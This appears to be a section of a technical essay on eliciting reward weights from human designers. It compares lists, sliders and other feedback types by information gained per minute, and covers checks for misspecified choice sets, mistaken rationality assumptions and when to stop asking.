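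The question should also state the range or use a unit with a familiar value. "How many dollars would you pay to avoid an overnight leg?" is clearer than "How important are overnight legs, from 0 to 9?", which doesn't define what a point is worth. A system can test whether a designer is responding to the range by asking the same swing question with two different ranges. If Alice says 67 points for both the usual list and the holiday list, her answers imply 33 cents an hour for the first and $1.67 for the second, which suggests she isn't adjusting for the range. The system should then keep her ordering of the features and infer the trade-off from her choices.

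Finally, the designer should see how her weights affect the results. Several tools already show this for rankings of products or other items. *Recent Research Advances on Interactive Machine Learning* (2018) describes WeightLifter, which shows how far the weights can move before a ranking changes, and Podium, which infers the weights after the user drags a few items into order. *LAPPI* (2025) describes sliders that update the results as the user moves them, and credits such feedback with giving people a sense of control. A sense of control doesn't guarantee accurate weights, since the practitioners who watched their clip rewards update after every change still mostly chose bad ones. WeightLifter's approach seems more useful, because it shows the designer which weights need care. For the two holiday flights that differ by four dollars and three hours, the cheaper flight ranks first until an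 hour is worth $1.33, so it makes no difference whether she values an hour at ten cents or a dollar.

Even under good conditions, a system should treat a stated weight as a measurement with some error. Alice's answer of "three dollars" for an overnight leg provided 3.2 bits when it was accurate to within 50 cents. If her answers are typically off by a factor of 1.5, it provides only about 0.6 bits, not much more than the 0.4 bits from her error-free choice of the daytime flight. An error by a factor of 1.5 is still much smaller than the factor of five that comes from ignoring the range on the holiday list.

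These conditions are hardest to meet for qualities without a natural unit. Someone weighting a chatbot's accuracy, brevity and warmth has no unit like dollars, and "more warmth" has no obvious endpoint. None of the experiments above tested weights of this kind. A developer could adapt swing weighting by showing people a cold reply and a warm reply to the same message, then a long one and a short one, and asking which improvement matters more and by how much. The weights would refer to those replies, so the developer would have to keep the replies with the weights.

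## Choosing the next question and checking the result

A list of candidates suits a designer who can't interpret the features or has to compare whole behaviours. A slider suits her when only a few weights are still uncertain, she understands those features, and moving the weights changes the behaviour. Each answer can change which format is suitable, so the system has to choose again before every question.

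### From broad questions to narrow ones

A system could combine lists and sliders like this:

1. It compares the behaviours that its candidate rewards produce in the training environment. If a feature has the same value in all of them, the designer needs to add an environment where it varies.
2. It shows short lists of very different behaviours and asks which feature decided each choice.
3. It looks for weights that are still uncertain and could change later decisions. If there are many, or the designer doesn't understand the features, it keeps using lists.
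4. If only one or two are left, it moves each weight across its whole range and counts the distinct behaviours. A slider that produces only two is really a question about a pair, unless the system also relies on the number itself.
5. It finds the best list and the best slider it can, divides each one's expected information gain by the time the designer is likely to need, and asks the question with the higher result.
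6. It updates its belief and returns to step 3.

Nobody has tested this whole sequence on people. Broad questions come first partly because they are easier. Early on, the plausible rewards favour very different behaviours, so the system can offer options that are far apart. Once only similar candidates are left, the options on a list would be nearly equal, but a designer who knows her own trade-off can still state it.

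### Information per minute

Suppose Alice takes 60 seconds to choose from a list of five options and 75 seconds to set a slider with nine positions. If she picks the wrong option 20% of the time, each choice gives 1.20 bits. If her slider answers are accurate to within one step, each answer leaves about three of the nine positions possible and so gives log₂(9/3), or about 1.58 bits.

| Question | Information | Time (invented) | Bits per minute |
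|---|---|---|---|
| List of five | 1.20 bits | 60 seconds | 1.20 |
| Slider, when every position counts | 1.58 bits | 75 seconds | 1.27 |
| Slider, when its positions produce only two behaviours | At most 1 bit | 75 seconds | At most 0.80 |

Small changes would reverse the slider's narrow win. The list would come out ahead if Alice took 80 seconds to set the slider, or if she erred on 18% of lists instead of 20%. The slider's loss in the last row is harder to reverse, because she would have to set the slider in under 50 seconds. A system can count the behaviours before it asks anything, but someone has to measure how long people take.

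In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured such times for a simpler task, judging whether words sound positive or negative. Participants either picked the most positive word from a list and labelled it, or ranked the whole list and marked where the positive words ended. Picking took about four seconds plus 0.6 seconds per word (83 people), and ranking took about 4.4 seconds per word (63 people). The researchers then simulated annotators from existing crowd ratings and counted how many answers it took to train a classifier to 75% accuracy. Multiplying the number of answers by the time per answer gives a rough total time.

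| Question | Time per answer | Answers needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 seconds | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 6.5 seconds | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and mark the positive ones | 17.3 seconds | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs far fewer answers than picking but saves no time. For picking, the expected information per second was highest with three words. Simulated annotators picking from ten words reduced the error faster per answer than those picking from three, but more slowly per minute. Expected information per second is an inexact measure, though. It was higher for ranking than for picking at every list length, but in the table picking is ahead of ranking at four words.

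The best number of options depends on how long each extra option takes compared with the fixed part of the question. If each robot clip added ten seconds, a question with three clips would have the same ratio of fixed time to time per option as one with three words only if the fixed part took about a minute. With a shorter introduction, pairs might be better.

### Questions that are easy to answer

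Dividing by time doesn't help if the designer answers quickly by guessing. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that has to learn how fast a person wants it to move, when every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible. It could ask whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1. Her answer would split the range in half, but she could hardly tell the two speeds apart.

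Asking her to choose between 2 and 8 metres per second splits the range at the same point as asking about 4.9 and 5.1. Suppose her ideal speed is 3, each metre per second away from it reduces her reward by one unit, and β is 1. She would answer correctly 55% of the time for 4.9 and 5.1, and 98% of the time for 2 and 8. The easier pair therefore has the higher expected information gain.

The researchers compared this measure with volume removal, which Basu and colleagues had used. Volume removal gives its highest score to a question with identical options. It has worked in practice only because the search usually stops at a lower-scoring question that happens to be more useful.

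Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that throws objects into baskets, and 12 people did the same with a real Fetch robot reaching past obstacles. Each participant compared 30 pairs of trajectories, half selected by information gain and half by volume removal, in random order. They rated the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, volume removal also produced significantly more pairs that people couldn't tell apart, and people preferred the final behaviour learned from information gain.

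That final preference matters most, because an easy question could still teach the robot little. But information gain still takes no account of how many features differ between the options. Bıyık and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to charge a cost for each question:

$$c = \epsilon - d_1 + d_2$$

Here *d*₁ is the largest difference between the two options on any feature, *d*₂ is the next largest, and ε sets the base penalty for each question. A pair that differs mainly on one feature gets a low penalty. The system subtracts the penalty from the information gain and asks the question with the highest result. The researchers tested the penalty only on simulated users.

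### Choosing among different kinds of feedback

A robot can also ask for a demonstration, a correction to its own trajectory, or a yes or no. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) chooses among these and comparisons of two trajectories. It treats every answer as accepting some trajectories and rejecting others, so it can compute the information gain of all four kinds of question on the same scale. It finds the most informative question of each kind, then asks the best of the four. A list or a slider would fit the same scheme, with the chosen behaviour accepted and the rest rejected, but *INQUIRE* didn't include either.

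They tested the system on four simulated problems with four or eight weights to learn, asking 20 questions in each. In most problems, the system requested one demonstration and then switched to comparisons. In the problem where it had to estimate weights directly and couldn't request demonstrations, it asked for corrections for the first 14 to 18 questions, then comparisons. On average across the problems, it performed better than any single kind of question and better than a fixed plan of three demonstrations followed by comparisons. The advantage was clearest when the robot had to ask every question from the same starting situation, where a second demonstration would mostly repeat the first.

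The teacher in these simulations never made mistakes. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) found that the best kind of feedback depends on how reliable the person is. Demonstrations were more informative at high values of β and comparisons at low ones, even when both had the same β. Starting with broad questions is therefore a sensible default, but the system should drop it when something else scores higher. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes a more cautious score, which picks the feedback with the highest information gain in the worst case.

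INQUIRE can also take effort into account. The researchers assigned effort values of 20 to a demonstration, 15 to a correction, 10 to a comparison and 5 to a yes-or-no answer, and the system divided each information gain by the logarithm of the effort value. It then asked more yes-or-no questions. But the logarithm shrinks the differences in effort. A demonstration has four times the effort value of a yes-or-no answer, yet the system prefers it if it provides more than about 1.9 times as much information. Doubling the values to 40 and 10 would lower that threshold to about 1.6, even though the relative effort is the same. Dividing by the effort value itself avoids this dependence on units.

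The relative effort assigned to demonstrations and comparisons was also an assumption. Merker and colleagues compared the workload reported by people who answered comparisons with that reported by an earlier group who gave demonstrations by moving a robot arm by hand. Physical demand was about eight times as high for demonstrations (31.7 against 3.8 on a 100-point scale), but overall workload was only 1.4 times as high, and with 12 people in each group that difference wasn't significant. A two-to-one ratio between demonstrations and comparisons is plausible for physical effort but may be too high for mental effort.

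### Features that the training environment lacks

Even well-chosen questions can't reveal the weight of a feature that never varies among the options. In Merker and colleagues' model of a person who attends only to the unsettled features, comparing two trajectories that match on those features gives no information.

This failure is easy to detect because the belief about the weight never changes. Suppose the system starts by treating every weight from −9 to 9 as equally likely, which gives a standard deviation of 5.2. If the standard deviation for lava is still 5.2 after 20 questions, the system has learned nothing about lava. Its average weight for lava is still zero, so a system that acts on the average reward will drive through lava as though it were harmless. Developers should check the uncertainty of each weight separately, because low overall uncertainty can hide one weight whose estimate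 never changed. This test can't find a feature that the system has wrongly discarded, because a discarded feature has no weight to inspect.

### Options that the designer didn't consider

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye. She never noticed the cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared both will infer that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

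An explicit list prevents this only if the designer looks at every option. Suppose Alice's list has all three flights, but she overlooks the seven-dollar one and picks the eight-dollar flight over the six-dollar one. The system starts by assigning equal probability to three candidate rewards, and β is 0.5.

| Possible true reward | Belief if the system knows she compared two flights | Belief if it assumes she compared three |
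|---|---|---|
| Price, stops and overnight legs matter | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Price and stops matter | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Only price matters | 0.23 | 0.47 |

Alice paid two dollars extra to avoid an overnight leg, but the system infers that she probably cares only about price. Under either of the other candidate rewards, rejecting the seven-dollar flight would mean passing up a much better option. Under the price-only reward, all three flights are close in value, so a strange choice is easier to explain as a mistake.

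Freedman and colleagues simulated a person who demonstrated the best route she had considered across a small grid with lava. They measured the damage from being wrong about which routes she had considered by comparing a robot that knew the set with one that assumed a different set.

| Routes the robot assumed she considered | Did she consider the best route? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| All of hers and some others | Yes | −0.04 |
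| Only some of hers | Yes | 0.04 |
| Some of hers and some others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of hers and some others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of hers and some others | No | 2.06 |

Regret here is the reward lost compared with the robot that knew the right set, so it can be negative when a wrong assumption happens to help. The median was zero in every row. The high average in the last row comes from a few extreme cases, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7. In these cases, the person's route could be the worst in the set the robot assumed, and the robot then learned the opposite of what she wanted.

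The researchers suggest assuming a larger set when in doubt, which makes the last row less likely. That is good advice for demonstrations, where the robot can't observe what the person considered. With a list, a record of which options Alice opened is a better guide. The system can also test an apparent rejection by showing her the rejected option beside her choice. If she now picks the seven-dollar flight, she probably missed it before.

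### A designer who errs more than the system expects

If the system assumes too high a β, it treats mistakes as firm preferences. Suppose the overnight penalty is either three dollars or one, with equal probability, and the system asks Alice to choose between the six- and eight-dollar flights. Her true penalty is three dollars, so she prefers the eight-dollar flight by one dollar. If her β is really 0.5, she picks the wrong flight 38% of the time. If she answers five times independently, there is a 28% chance that most of her answers are wrong.

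If the wrong penalty wins three answers to two, a system that uses her true β assigns it a 62% probability, while a system that sets β to 5 assigns it 99.3%. Setting β too low does less harm, because more questions can make up the difference. With β at 0.1, five correct answers raise the probability of the right penalty only to 62%, compared with 92% under the correct β.

Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry in simulation and advise choosing a low β when there is no good estimate. To estimate β, they told each person which reward function to use, asked 20 questions (five for each of four reward functions), and fitted β to the answers. Fitting β improved learning in simulation and with real people. But someone following a stated reward function doesn't have to work out what she wants, so this test may overestimate how reliably a designer answers questions about her own preferences.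 *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β from answer to answer, according to how reliable each answer is likely to be.

### Checks with repeated and new choices

Repeating a few questions, in a different order and after a delay, can show that β is far too high. At a β of 5, Alice should answer the question about the six- and eight-dollar flights the same way twice about 99% of the time. If she repeats ten questions of that difficulty, the chance that she changes three or more answers at that β is about one in 4,000. Three changes would therefore be enough to reject a β of 5, though ten repeats are too few to measure her error rate with the agreement formula. Repeats also can't reveal a mistake that she makes every time.

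A stricter test is to hold back some answers and see whether the learned reward predicts them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) uses the likelihood of people's answers to measure how well a model of their choices fits. The average of −log₂ *p* measures the fit in bits, where *p* is the probability the system assigned to the answer the person then gave. Lower is better, and guessing evenly between two options scores 1 bit.

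Suppose the system predicts 20 held-out choices with 90% confidence in each. If it gets 18 right, its average log loss is 0.47 bits. If it gets 14 right, or 70%, its loss is 1.10 bits, which is worse than guessing. In the second case, the system has learned something about Alice, but its confidence is much too high. The held-out questions should resemble the decisions the system will face. Questions selected by information gain are a poor test because the system picks them for being hard to predict.

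Neither check covers situations unlike the training environment. To test those, the system can plan in new environments and ask the designer to choose between its preferred behaviour and a strong alternative. *Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on visual identification, suggests how to pick the alternative. Its system first selects questions by the expected fall in entropy per unit of cost. Once one candidate passes a confidence threshold, the system switches to questions whose answers would best separate that candidate from all the others, again per unit of cost. If the leading candidate changes, the confirmation starts again. Similarly, an assistant that had settled on a $3 overnight penalty could offer Alice a daytime flight for $2.50 more and then one for $3.50 more. If $3 is right, she should accept the first and refuse the second.

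| Problem | Repeated questions | Held-out choices in the old environment | Choices in new environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| β far too high | Reveal it | Reveal it | Reveal it |
| Overlooked options | Reveal it if she notices them the second time | Reveal it if shown in pairs | Reveal it if shown in pairs |
| Feature absent from training | Miss it | Miss it | Reveal it if the feature is present |
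| False confidence in a linear reward | Miss it | May miss it | Reveal it if the environments separate the features |

Passing every test limits the risk of failure but doesn't remove it. If the designer approves the behaviour in all 20 new environments, the system could still fail in 14% of such environments, because a system with that failure rate would pass all 20 tests about 5% of the time.

### When to stop asking

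Bıyık and colleagues propose stopping when even the best question would take more effort than its expected information is worth. This requires converting between effort and bits of information. Using 100 simulated users, they chose how much weight to give a question's effort, and the rule then stopped close to the best moment for 100 other simulated users. The information-gain baseline in *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) also includes an explicit scale factor for this conversion.

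They also prove that the rule is optimal, assuming the later questions are fixed in advance. A system that adapts its questions can stop asking too soon. Suppose Alice minds either stops or overnight legs, and minds them either a little or a lot, with all four cases equally likely. Asking which one she minds gives 1 bit, but the system deducts 1.05 for asking. Asking whether she minds overnight legs a lot gives 0.81 bits, and the system deducts 0.85. Neither question gives a net gain, so the system stops asking. But if it had asked the first question and she had named overnight legs, the second would have given a full bit. Together, the two answers would have given 2 bits, more than the total deduction of 1.90. The same would be true if she had named stops, as long as the deduction for asking whether she minds them a lot is also 0.85.

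Measuring a question's value in bits also gives credit for knowledge that the system will never use. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a learner trying to identify the reward may ask about situations it already knows to avoid, while one that only needs a good policy can skip them. In simulations with many outcome measures, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found that choosing questions by information gain can favor regions where the candidates disagree only because there is little data. A method that asked about unresolved preference boundaries was more robust.

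When the system knows which decisions lie ahead, it can value a question by how much regret the answer would prevent. In the original example, after one answer, the assistant put a 60% probability on Alice minding overnight legs but still preferred the overnight flight, with an expected regret of 60 cents. Another answer to the same question would lower the expected regret to 44 cents, so it is worth 16 cents if she makes one such purchase and $16 if she makes a hundred.

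This measure also fails if the system looks only one question ahead. Before Alice's first answer, the probability was 39%, and neither possible answer would have changed the purchase. The question was worth nothing by itself, but two in a row were worth about six cents per purchase. A system should therefore estimate the value of short sequences of questions before it stops asking. It should also keep its final belief about every weight. If a later environment contains a feature and the answers never changed the system's belief about that feature's weight, the system has to ask again before it acts there.
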